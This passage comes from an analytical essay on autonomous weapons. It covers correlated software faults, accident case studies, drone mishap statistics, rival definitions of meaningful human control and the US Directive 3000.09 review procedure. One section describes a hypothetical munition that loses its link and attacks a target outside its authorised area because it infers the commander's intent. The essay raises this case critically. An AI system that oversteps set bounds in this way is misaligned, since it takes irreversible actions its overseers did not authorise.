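A reusable drone with several missiles could do more harm than either. An autonomous one could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If the drone was semi-autonomous, an operator who saw one strike go wrong could refuse the next. Scharre expects the operator to limit the damage, but not to prevent every failure.

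Identical weapons also have identical faults. Scharre writes that on the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific, all the onboard computers of eight aircraft shut down when they crossed the international date line. People are less likely to all fail in the same way because they "tend to be idiosyncratic", in Scharre's words. If several crews found the storm radar from the earlier example, one might attack it, another might hesitate, and a third might call somebody who knew about the weather station.

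Some shared faults would be hard to foresee because no person would make the same mistake. Scharre cites an experiment in which neural networks identified images as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, although people saw only static or wavy lines. Scharre also draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that accidents are inevitable over a long enough time in complex systems where one failure quickly causes another. Perrow's more troubling point is that nobody can reliably calculate the accident rate in advance. Inevitability alone is a weak objection, because rifles will also cause accidents eventually.

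A fleet of autonomous weapons might attack its own army, which gives even a commander who doesn't care about civilians a reason to worry. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* describes the risk of friendly fire at machine speed as an incentive for armies to keep people involved in decisions to attack.

### The same error rate with and without a shared fault

Suppose an army has 100 armed drones, each carrying six missiles and making two attacks an hour. After three hours they have made 600 attacks and used up their missiles. On average, 1% of attacks hit the wrong target, but the errors can be distributed in very different ways.

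If each drone has its own human operator, each attack might have an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The army would then expect an average of 6 wrong attacks per operation. About 96% of the time there would be between 2 and 11, and the chance of more than 20 would be roughly one in a million.

If the drones are autonomous and run the same software, they might make no mistakes in 99 operations out of 100. In the remaining operation, a local condition, such as an unfamiliar type of civilian lorry, makes every attack wrong. If nobody notices for three hours, all 600 attacks hit the wrong target, which still averages 6 mistakes per operation across the 100.

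The number of attacks before anyone notices is $n = N \times r \times T$, where $N$ is the number of drones, $r$ is the number of attacks each makes per hour and $T$ is the time in hours until somebody notices the fault. If $e$ is the average error rate, the standard deviations, which measure how widely the number of wrong attacks varies between operations, are

$$\sigma_{\text{independent}} = \sqrt{n\,e(1-e)} \qquad\qquad \sigma_{\text{shared}} = n\sqrt{e(1-e)}$$

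The second is $\sqrt{n}$ times the first. With 600 attacks, they are about 60 and 2.4.

The commander might not learn of the fault from experience, because there is a 37% chance that it would not appear in 100 operations. In that case, the software would have a perfect record, while human operators would have made about 600 wrong attacks over the same number of operations.

Changing the set-up changes the worst case and the average by different amounts:

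| Set-up | Wrong attacks if the fault appears | Average per operation with shared software | Average per operation with independent human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drones, fault noticed after 3 hours | 600 | 6 | 6 |
| Fault noticed after 30 minutes, and the army stops the drones | 100 | 1 | 6 |
| One missile per drone | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 10 drones | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Four separate programs, each on 25 drones | Usually 150 | 6 | 6 |

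The best reply to Scharre is that a fault that ruins every attack is easy to spot, and engineers can then correct it on all the drones at once. Scattered human errors give them no single fault to fix. In the half-hour row, where detection is quick, the software would make a sixth as many wrong attacks as the people would. This reply works for drones that send back pictures and obey a recall, but not for munitions that are out of contact, because nobody may learn of the fault until the last one has attacked.

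Using four programs instead of one limits the worst case, but only if the programs have different weaknesses. It also makes a fault in at least one program about four times as likely in any given operation.

The example exaggerates the contrast. A real fault would seldom make every attack wrong, but even if only a third were wrong, that would be 200 wrong attacks. People's errors are not independent either, since crews share training, orders and displays. If 100 operators approved whatever the same program suggested, there could still be 600 wrong attacks. An operator can protect against a shared fault only if they have information the software lacks or notice the results in time to stop.

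The concentration of wrong attacks matters as well as their average number. Six hundred in one afternoon may kill as many people as six in each of 100 operations, but 600 on friendly troops could wreck a brigade, and 600 on a neighbouring country's vehicles could start a war. Scharre notes that a reusable drone, unlike a munition, can patrol during a crisis, before fighting begins. If the drone is armed and autonomous, its software might then determine whether fighting begins.

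### The South African gun accident

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. Early reports suggested that a robot had gone out of control. In *9 killed in army horror*, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) described a "computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty.

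In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave Parliament a different account. Eight twin-barrelled guns stood 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The crews had set them to manual mode, in which the crew aims the barrels and clamps them in position. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within set boundaries as they move. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When it fired again, it swung left towards the other crews, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

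In January 2008, an army board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that a connection between the hand-drive selector and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defence artillery, disputed parts of this. Soon after the accident, he told ITWeb he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s, and he suspected faulty software and missing safeguards. The board and the police later ruled out software and negligence as causes. In *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), Young still alleged negligence, but now pointed to the lack of end-stops, which keep a gun from swinging outside a set arc.

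A broken connection and missing end-stops could both have contributed, since the broken connection would let the gun swing and there would be no end-stops to halt it. Outsiders could do little to check this. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* records an opposition politician still asking a later minister to publish the finished inquiry.

According to the official account, the gun was not acting as an autonomous weapon, because its crew had aimed it and no software chose a target. The accident better illustrates the danger of a weapon without a reliable barrier against pointing at its own side. The sheared pins are closer to Scharre's concern, since a fifth of the guns had the same defect and nobody had warned the army. But the guns did not all fail together. Two days earlier, another battery had fired at least 500 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble. Unlike metal parts, which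 break at different times, copies of a program can all make the same mistake the first time the wrong conditions arise.

### The drone boats off California

In July 2025, two unmanned boats collided during a US Navy test off California. According to Reuters, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier, another unmanned boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the sea. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

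An anonymous source with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error. The source said communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and the external software meant to control them autonomously. The Navy and the two boat makers declined to comment, so this explanation comes from only one person.

The collision supports using unmanned boats, because a crew on either one could have died. The capsizing shows that people still have to tow, test and repair the machines. Neither accident involved choosing a target. Nobody can calculate an accident rate to compare with that of crewed boats without knowing how many hours the unmanned boats had run.

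### What mishap rates can show

The best comparative figures are for aircraft. The US Air Force counts a mishap as Class A if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or causes more than $2.5 million in damage. Class B covers less severe injuries and damage of at least $600,000. Air Force Times published the following rates per 100,000 flying hours for the 2023 fiscal year, to which the last row adds the totals:

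| | Crewed aircraft | Unmanned aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1.18 | 2.91 |
| Class B | 1.95 | 0.23 |
| Both classes | 3.13 | 3.14 |

Unmanned aircraft had about two and a half times the rate of Class A mishaps that crewed aircraft had, but the combined rates were almost identical. Perhaps a pilot on board can often bring a damaged aircraft home when a remote pilot would lose it. Designers may also fit fewer backup systems to an aircraft that carries nobody. The rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Six of the ten aircraft the Air Force lost that year were Reapers. It also lost three crewed jets, whose pilots all ejected safely.

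A single year's figures are unreliable. The Reaper had more mishaps than any other Air Force aircraft but only ten across both classes, so chance could easily move the unmanned rate by a third. Rates also vary for reasons unrelated to crews. The Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reports that the US military's rate of severe accidents rose 55% in four years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that the number then fell from 54 in 2024 to 39 in 2025.

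Comparisons of accident rates also need to account for a fleet's age. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, point out that an aircraft type's cumulative accident rate generally falls as it flies more hours. Comparing a type with 140,000 flying hours to one with 4 million therefore tends to make the newer one look worse. They instead compared the Reaper's early record with the early records of several crewed aircraft.

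Some published figures do not allow a comparison between crewed and unmanned aircraft. Naval Safety Command (2024) gives a Class A rate of 1.41 per 100,000 flying hours for all naval aviation in the 2024 fiscal year, based on 11 mishaps, and 1.15 for crewed aircraft alone, based on 9. Both rates imply about 780,000 flying hours. The unmanned hours must be either very few or missing from the total, so subtracting one figure from the other does not give a usable rate for unmanned aircraft.

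Wartime losses are even harder to interpret. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 14 Air Force aircraft were destroyed in 2026 by late May and links the losses to the war in Iran, but it does not separate crewed aircraft from unmanned ones. Even separate figures could mislead, because commanders may send Reaper drones where they would not risk a crew, so a high loss rate might mean that the drones were protecting people as intended. In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, but that figure doesn't measure how often they hit the wrong people.

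Pilots control the Reaper remotely, so its crashes provide little evidence about autonomy. Task & Purpose counts 12 Reapers lost in accidents outside combat since 2021, and reports that investigators attributed some to mechanical failures and others to pilots' mistakes. The aircraft data suggest that removing the crew prevents crew deaths when an aircraft crashes, but has not made crashes rarer. They do not show whether a weapon that selects its own targets attacks the wrong ones more or less often than a person would.

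To find out whether removing people makes weapons safer, an army would have to count wrong attacks by crewed, remotely operated and autonomous weapons on similar missions. If it used autonomous weapons mostly at sea and crewed aircraft mostly over towns, the autonomous weapons could look safer because there were fewer civilians nearby. The count would also have to cover many conditions, because a fault shared by identical drones might appear only in terrain where they haven't yet been used.

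## When meaningful human control is retained

Autonomous weapons might not be under human control even if an army could prove that they hit fewer wrong targets than its soldiers do. The most common term for this control is "meaningful human control". Nearly everyone in the debate wants some human control over weapons, but they disagree about how much is needed, at what stage, and over what.

### What the phrase rules out

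The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns to limit the harm from weapons. Weeks earlier, a defence minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence note described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds, and said that letting the drone fire by itself would be "only a small technical step". The note added that this would be entirely legal if the drone's control system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 wanted a standard that would stop a government from promising human control while keeping that option open.

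The group's managing partner, Richard Moyes, and the political scientist Heather Roff later explained what the phrase excludes in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016). They start from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, does not have control in any substantive sense.

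In 2013, Article 36 listed three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular object, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects.
- **Action.** A person must take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

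These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon makes several attacks that each need fresh consideration.

Roff and Moyes base meaningful human control on the law of war, which requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They infer that someone must make a legal judgement about each attack at the tactical level, so a general's approval of a month-long campaign is not enough. They also ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology and the potential for timely intervention. That intervention may come from another machine or process, so a monitor that turns a munition back at the edge of its area might count.

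### Informed decisions

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with the weapons that armies already use. They reasoned that a definition of meaningful human control that ruled out uncontroversial weapons would win little support and would miss what is new about autonomy. For example, they consider a fighter pilot to be in control even when firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, where the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers.

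They contrast the pilot with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, firing a weapon each time. The pilot combines the computer's information with other knowledge about the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. The person in the room judges nothing. From such cases, Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful human control:

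1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have sufficient information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Design, testing and training ensure effective control over the weapon's use.

Human control can be meaningful even if no single person has complete information, because operators may rely on other people's decisions as long as each person is accountable for their own. It also doesn't require anyone to be able to recall the weapon after launch. Automatic ship defences meet the standard because the crew sets the rules, switches the system on and can switch it off.

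This account is easier for armies to accept than Article 36's, partly because it is guided by present practice. That is also its main weakness, since present practice might include too little control. Horowitz and Scharre also leave open whether people must control each attack or only the broader use of force, and whether meaningful human control is a way of complying with existing law or an extra requirement. If it is an extra requirement, a weapon could comply with every current rule of war and still be illegal. In a statement to states in Geneva, their think tank, CNAS (2015), took no position on whether the concept was useful or necessary.

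### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a test that doesn't depend on how close a person is to the trigger. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may lack this control because they see a good reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour but can't act on it. The paper extends the theory to people and machines that act together, and gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

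The tracking condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. These may be the reasons of a commander, a designer or a legislator, not necessarily those of the operator. The system must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons, and act differently if the facts were different. One example of failure is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A munition that recognises radar trucks by the dirt tracks under them would also fail the condition, even if it hit only radars.

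The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and to recognize that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present at the attack. A driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible for a crash, because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for what a munition does an hour after launch.

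Tracing can fail even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the programmers know that the munition confuses weather radars with military ones, but expect its users to allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility for the attack but thinks the software is nearly perfect. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for it, so on this account nobody has meaningful control.

A system can meet both conditions and still do something terrible. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to attack a town, the weapon is doing what the commander wants, and it is clear whom to prosecute. The account therefore separates who controls a weapon from whether they use it well. Its weak point is the word "relevant", because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept, people who disagree about which moral reasons matter will also disagree about whether a weapon tracks them.

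### Control spread over many people

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof objects that most discussions of control look for it in the wrong place. Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that draws on research with more than 50 practitioners, describes an F-16 pilot on a routine mission to bomb a military compound. The night is cloudy with heavy rain, so the pilot will probably never see the target. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander approved the target before take-off, and others estimated the harm to civilians and recommended the weapon. The pilot flies to the release area, the computer suggests when to drop the satellite-guided bomb, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

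Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm, choose weapons and carry out the attack. Someone who looked only at the cockpit might compare this pilot to the person with the light bulb, so it is better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. In her 2019 article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

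The F-16 case is good evidence against judging control by the last button press, but weaker evidence that people keep control when a weapon selects its own target, because people had checked the particular compound. Distributing control also makes it easier to lose. If the lawyer assumes that the analyst checked for a clinic, and the analyst assumes that the lawyer did, nobody has checked, however many people took part. Ekelhof doesn't say how much control the organisation must keep, but leaves room for meaningful human control as a threshold.

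### Judgment or command instead of control

The United States uses a different phrase. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to make weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". According to a Congressional Research Service primer, this requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

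Horowitz and Scharre list the measures in the 2012 directive that were meant to ensure such judgment, including hardware and software safeguards, realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits, and training. An inspector can check all of these but could not use them to show that a commander's judgment on a particular day was appropriate, because the directive sets no minimum for how much information or time to think a commander must have.

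Judgment and control may be more similar than they sound. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff recalls that Moyes's original arguments did not require physical control of an autonomous weapon, and that their joint paper counted systems, processes and doctrines as part of control. Unlike the Pentagon, however, Roff and Moyes require a human legal judgment for each attack.

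Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with "meaningful human command", a term they credit to a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt. Devitt proposed directives that set out in advance what a weapon may do, modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues draw instead on mission command, in which commanders state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the method. They treat the machine as a subordinate, and their main test is whether the commander has given it clear intent and limits, not whether an operator can watch and interrupt it.

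Two objections to meaningful human control depend on a demanding definition of it, as a supervisory relationship with direct oversight and the ability to intervene. The objections are that this wastes the advantages of autonomy and gives the enemy a radio link to jam. Neither applies to Horowitz and Scharre's version, because it doesn't require a link after launch.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with an unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed and to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, and when the vehicle's message doesn't get through, it takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves, and Hepworth and colleagues treat the vehicle's decision as the kind of initiative a good subordinate would show.

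That seems right for an ambulance, but a weapon's limits would have to override the commander's intent. Suppose the radar-hunting munition loses its link and finds a radar truck just outside its search area. If it infers that the commander wanted radars destroyed and attacks, it has left its operational envelope, and later approval cannot undo any deaths. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to act within certified bounds, but their own example shows how a machine might treat a bound as flexible.

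### Six hard cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on the same cases. Most of these verdicts are inferences, since the accounts cover only some of the cases.

| Case | Article 36 | Horowitz and Scharre | Tracking and tracing | Distributed control | "Appropriate" judgment | Human command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mine on a road | No | Only if civilians can't reach it | No | Doubtful | Outside the directive | No |
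| A ship defence in automatic mode | If one raid is one attack | Yes | If only threats fit the profile | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| A munition after two hours without a link | No | If the first information is still good enough | Rarely | Doubtful | Possible, after senior review | Yes, within its orders |
| A drone that finishes an attack on a target a person chose | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it stays on that target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
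| A swarm approved with one click | Only if it is one attack | If the information covers every target | Depends on the software and its users | If others checked each target | Probably | Yes, with clear limits |
| An operator who approves everything in seconds | No | No | Possibly, through other people | If others checked each target | Unclear | Depends on the commander |

A soldier buries an anti-vehicle mine, and a lorry drives over it three months later. The soldier understood the mine and chose to lay it, so the tracing condition is met. The tracking condition is not, because the mine responds to weight, and an ambulance can weigh as much as an armoured car. An army could partly fix this by fencing the road so that only military vehicles can reach the mine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars, which could have their own lanes if they can't deal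 safely with cyclists. Human command fits the mine worst, since a mine can't interpret an order.

Suppose a ship's captain switches a defensive gun to automatic during a missile attack over open sea. Horowitz and Scharre explicitly approve of such systems. Article 36 was more cautious. It noted supporters' argument that operators understand the sensor and control where and for how long the system operates, but complained that British doctrine didn't say how tight those limits must be. The captain's decision may cover all six missiles in a raid if they count as one attack, but it can't cover everything the gun does if left on automatic for a week. Hepworth and colleagues make increased autonomy a necessary condition of human command, so that the machine can interpret the commander's intent. The gun is too simple for that, yet a captain plainly commands the ship's guns, so their account seems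 to suit robotic subordinates better than ordinary weapons.

**The munition without a link.** Suppose a version of the munition with a larger fuel tank finds a radar truck two hours after losing contact. The officer who approved the mission chose a type of target, an area and a time, but nobody chose this truck. Article 36 would probably object that the officer's information is too old. Horowitz and Scharre could accept the attack over an empty desert but not near a town. No analyst or lawyer checked this target, so the attack lacks the decision that Ekelhof's F-16 pilot could rely on, though distributed control might seem to permit the attack because many people planned the mission. Supporters of human command would be the most comfortable with the attack, because they want machines to keep working when communications fail.

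If an operator selects a tank as a drone's target and jamming cuts the link 30 seconds before impact, human control is retained under every account in the table, provided that the drone keeps following the same tank. If its software switches to a passing bus, the drone no longer responds to the operator's reason for attacking. Critics who insist on being able to cancel every attack would object even if the drone stayed on the tank, because the operator could not call it off in the last 30 seconds.

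A commander might see 40 targets on a map and click once to send a swarm of 40 drones. If the targets are tanks in a column on two kilometres of road, the click resembles an order to attack the column, and Article 36 could treat it as one attack. If they are vehicles in 30 villages, each needs its own judgement, and a commander who spends a minute on the map has 1.5 seconds for each. Ekelhof would want to know what happened before the click. If analysts had spent ten minutes on each target, the commander's speed would matter much less.

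Article 36 and the light-bulb example were meant to exclude the operator who approves everything, a case that automation bias makes realistic. Under tracking and tracing, however, the system could still be under control even though the operator contributed nothing, provided that the software reliably responded to the right reasons and that its designers or a commander understood it and accepted responsibility. This follows from not requiring control at the trigger, though many people will find it hard to accept.

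### Is setting the limits already control?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that people exercise control when they set a weapon's operating limits. On this view, a munition that can attack only one type of radar, in one valley, for half an hour is carrying out a human decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this argument by the lawyer Mark Roorda, who argues that people keep control if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself.

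The argument assumes that the limits constrain the weapon. This is mostly true of limits on time and place, which simple software can enforce. It also assumes that the person who sets the limits understands how the weapon will behave within them, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt. Before launch, a commander would have to consider the weapon's range and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether it needs extra supervision, whether it can be deactivated, how well it resists tampering, and how well its operators are trained. Commanders may be unable to assess all of this even if a procedure requires it.

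The least secure assumption is that what the commander knew at launch will still be true at the time of the attack, which is plausible only if the limits on area and time are tight. Chin and colleagues, in their general theory of control, hold that being in control includes the ability to reset goals as well as set them at the start. A commander who cannot recall a munition after launch lacks this ability and could not stop the attack if a ceasefire were declared.

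Article 36's more basic reply is that no one expects armies to use autonomous weapons without setting some limits, so if any limits were enough, every weapon would meet the standard. This shows that setting limits isn't always control, but leaves open whether sufficiently narrow limits can be. An officer who has just looked at a valley and sends a munition there for five minutes knows about as much as one who orders artillery fire. Setting limits therefore counts as control for short missions in well-known places, but not for long searches.

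### Does control require an off switch?

The opposite argument is that people don't control a weapon they can't stop. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, listed minimum standards that Horowitz and Scharre quote. Under these standards, a commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. The attack must involve active thought and enough time for deliberation, and there must be a way to suspend or abort it rapidly.

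Horowitz and Scharre answer that people have never been able to recall a thrown rock, and have fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. By the committee's standards, armies have hardly ever had meaningful control. This is a strong objection to a universal rule, but a rock or an artillery shell lands soon after it is launched, so the facts have little time to change.

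Suppose that an event which would make a commander call off an attack, such as the arrival of a refugee convoy, happens near the target once every ten hours on average. If such events come at random, the chance of at least one is:

| Weapon | Time beyond recall | Chance of such an event |
|---|---|---|
| Drone finishing an attack on a chosen target | 30 seconds | 0.08% |
| Artillery shell | 1 minute | 0.17% |
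| Loitering munition without a link | 2 hours | 18% |

The precedent of the rock therefore supports weapons that cannot be recalled for a minute, but gives almost no support to those that cannot be recalled for hours.

The argument for an off switch also assumes that a person must operate it. Roff and Moyes allow another system to intervene, which would work for a munition that strays over a boundary but not for one whose target has surrendered by radio. An off switch is not enough for control, either. A second button marked "stop" would not give control to the person in the room with the light bulb, because they would not know when to press it.

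### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, meaningful human control risks being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, find that even supporters are far from agreeing on what the term means, and treat it as a placeholder.

People may still be able to apply the concept of meaningful human control without an agreed definition, because they can agree on clear cases. In all the accounts above, a drone that finishes an attack on a chosen target is under meaningful human control. The law of war also relies on terms without exact boundaries, such as the rule that civilian harm must not be "excessive". Lawyers can use these terms because they have decades of examples and arguments to draw on. There are fewer for meaningful human control, but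 that would change if states applied it.

People disagree about what humans are supposed to control. In 2014, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were using "meaningful human control" to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. These meanings can lead to opposite conclusions about whether control is retained. For example, a crew may have excellent control over a munition, in that it always flies where they send it, but no control over which truck it attacks.

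Even "individual attacks" is imprecise. Roff and Moyes worry that armies will stretch the legal term "attack" to cover a whole campaign, so that one human decision at the start appears to satisfy the law. They want a requirement for human control to prevent this, but they admit that the law doesn't settle how close together the targets must be or how long an attack may last. A commander could therefore approve a day of strikes across a province and call it one attack. The requirement can't prevent that unless states also agree on some limits to an attack.

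Some critics complain that the phrase "meaningful human control" is redundant. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, a commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that the law of war already requires commanders to gather relevant information before an attack, so a separate requirement for information adds nothing. This objection is hard to reconcile with the charge that the phrase is vague, because a requirement that repeats the law is as clear as the law. It also applies to only part of the standard, since existing law does not expressly require meaningful human control over every attack, as Article 36 pointed out in 2013.

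### Does the vagueness help agreement?

Roff and Moyes see the openness of the phrase "meaningful human control" as useful. They treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to define the control they want, and the whole phrase as "a space for discussion and negotiation". There is some evidence that the phrase started such a discussion. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), another post on the ICRC's blog, reported that both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons wanted some degree of human control.

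Agreement on a phrase is progress only if the talks then narrow the differences behind it. Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN expert group in Geneva has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording combines the American term, "judgement", with Article 36's term, "control", which suggests that diplomats have broadened the phrase more than they have agreed on what it means.

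The vagueness also becomes a bigger problem once a rule depends on it. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The scope of a ban on weapons defined this way would depend on how the phrase is read. It would allow the munition over an empty desert under Horowitz and Scharre's reading, but probably not under Article 36's. One state could therefore keep buying weapons that another signatory thought the treaty had banned.

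Ekelhof adds that a rule based on a mistaken picture of present targeting could weaken existing law. For example, if states defined control by what a pilot sees, they would have to either ban ordinary bombing through cloud or accept that a pilot who sees nothing has meaningful control, which could later be used to justify much weaker control. An open definition is therefore more useful at the start of a negotiation than in the final text.

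### Attempts to measure control

*Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes a test of meaningful human control based on time, geography and discernment. Time and geography can be specified in minutes and square kilometres, but discernment is much harder to quantify.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, go further and calculate a score. They designed it for cyber weapons, which attack computer systems, but the questions would be much the same for a munition. An assessor gives a weapon between 0 and 1 for how well the state that uses it understands it ($U$), can predict its targets ($P$), can override it ($O$), has time to intervene ($T$) and can audit it afterwards ($A$). The score is

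$$0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A$$

and the weapon has to reach a threshold of

$$0.70\pi + 0.30\left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the possible target most likely to be civilian really is civilian, and $R$ is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. With $R$ at 15, the threshold is 0.875 if $\pi$ is 0.85 and 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian. None of the eleven state cyber operations examined scored above 0.66. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, scored 0.44.

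The score helps assessors see where they disagree, for example about prediction but not about auditing. But good marks in some areas can offset a failure in another. A weapon that nobody could stop would score 0.70 if it was perfect in every other respect, enough to pass whenever $\pi$ was 0.6 or less. To prevent this, Nayak and colleagues require a separate check of each part, in which the score for override must reach about 0.93. A munition that cannot be recalled can therefore never pass, even over an empty desert. The method thus builds in one side of the argument about off switches instead of settling it. Nayak and colleagues call the weights and the threshold's parameters illustrative, and note that no court has adopted the figure of 15.

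Testers could test tracking and tracing more directly. They could prepare 200 pairs of scenes that are identical except for one fact that should matter, such as a school bus parked beside the radar truck. If the munition attacked the truck in every scene without a bus and held fire in 180 of the 200 scenes with one, it would track that fact 90% of the time. If the fact were a ceasefire, a munition with no radio link to receive word of it would track it 0% of the time.

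The same scenes could test whether anyone understands the weapon. Before seeing the results, the commander would predict how often it would attack with the bus there. A commander who predicted no attacks when the weapon made 20 would not understand it well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Testers could then ask the programmers and the commander separately who would be responsible for those 20 attacks. If each named the other, the weapon would fail however well it had scored on the scenes.

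## The rules states have written and the rules they are negotiating

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the most detailed public rules are national ones. The United States has published a procedure for approving such weapons, while Britain and China have set out broader positions. States have discussed common rules in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

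### Which American weapons need a senior review

The current American procedure is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It adds a senior review to the usual testing, safety checks and legal review, but only for some weapons. A programme office can find out whether it needs one by answering three questions:

1. Does the weapon have any mode in which it is meant to select and engage targets without further input from an operator? If not, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.
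2. If it does, is its intended use one of the exempt ones?
3. If it isn't exempt, have officials already approved it, and is it still within the scope of what they approved?

Three uses of autonomous weapons are exempt. An operator-supervised weapon may defend a base, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it against attacks that are "time-critical" or overwhelming in number. It may also defend deployed vehicles and vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous. In both cases it may target only materiel, meaning equipment and not people. The third exempt use is non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming a radar.

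Applied to some imaginary weapons, the procedure might give these results:

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A munition that attacks only the truck an operator picks | No |
| The same munition with a second mode that picks its own trucks | Yes |
| The radar-hunting munition from earlier sections | Yes |
| A ship's supervised gun that shoots down incoming missiles | No |
| The same gun on an unmanned boat, protecting that boat | No |
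| A supervised gun that guards a base by firing at people | Yes |
| An approved munition that engineers retrain to attack a very different target | Yes, again |

The exemption for weapons that defend unmanned vehicles applies even when the attack is not time-critical, so the operator might have plenty of time to decide personally whether to fire. "Materiel" may also include equipment with people inside, so an exempt gun defending an unmanned boat might fire at a crewed speedboat and kill everyone on it.

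An exempt weapon still needs ordinary approval, and its programme must document why it is exempt, both before development and before fielding. Commanders may not use the weapon for any purpose outside the exemption. If a navy switched the ship's gun from defence to hunting small boats by itself, the gun would need the senior review.

### Two approvals

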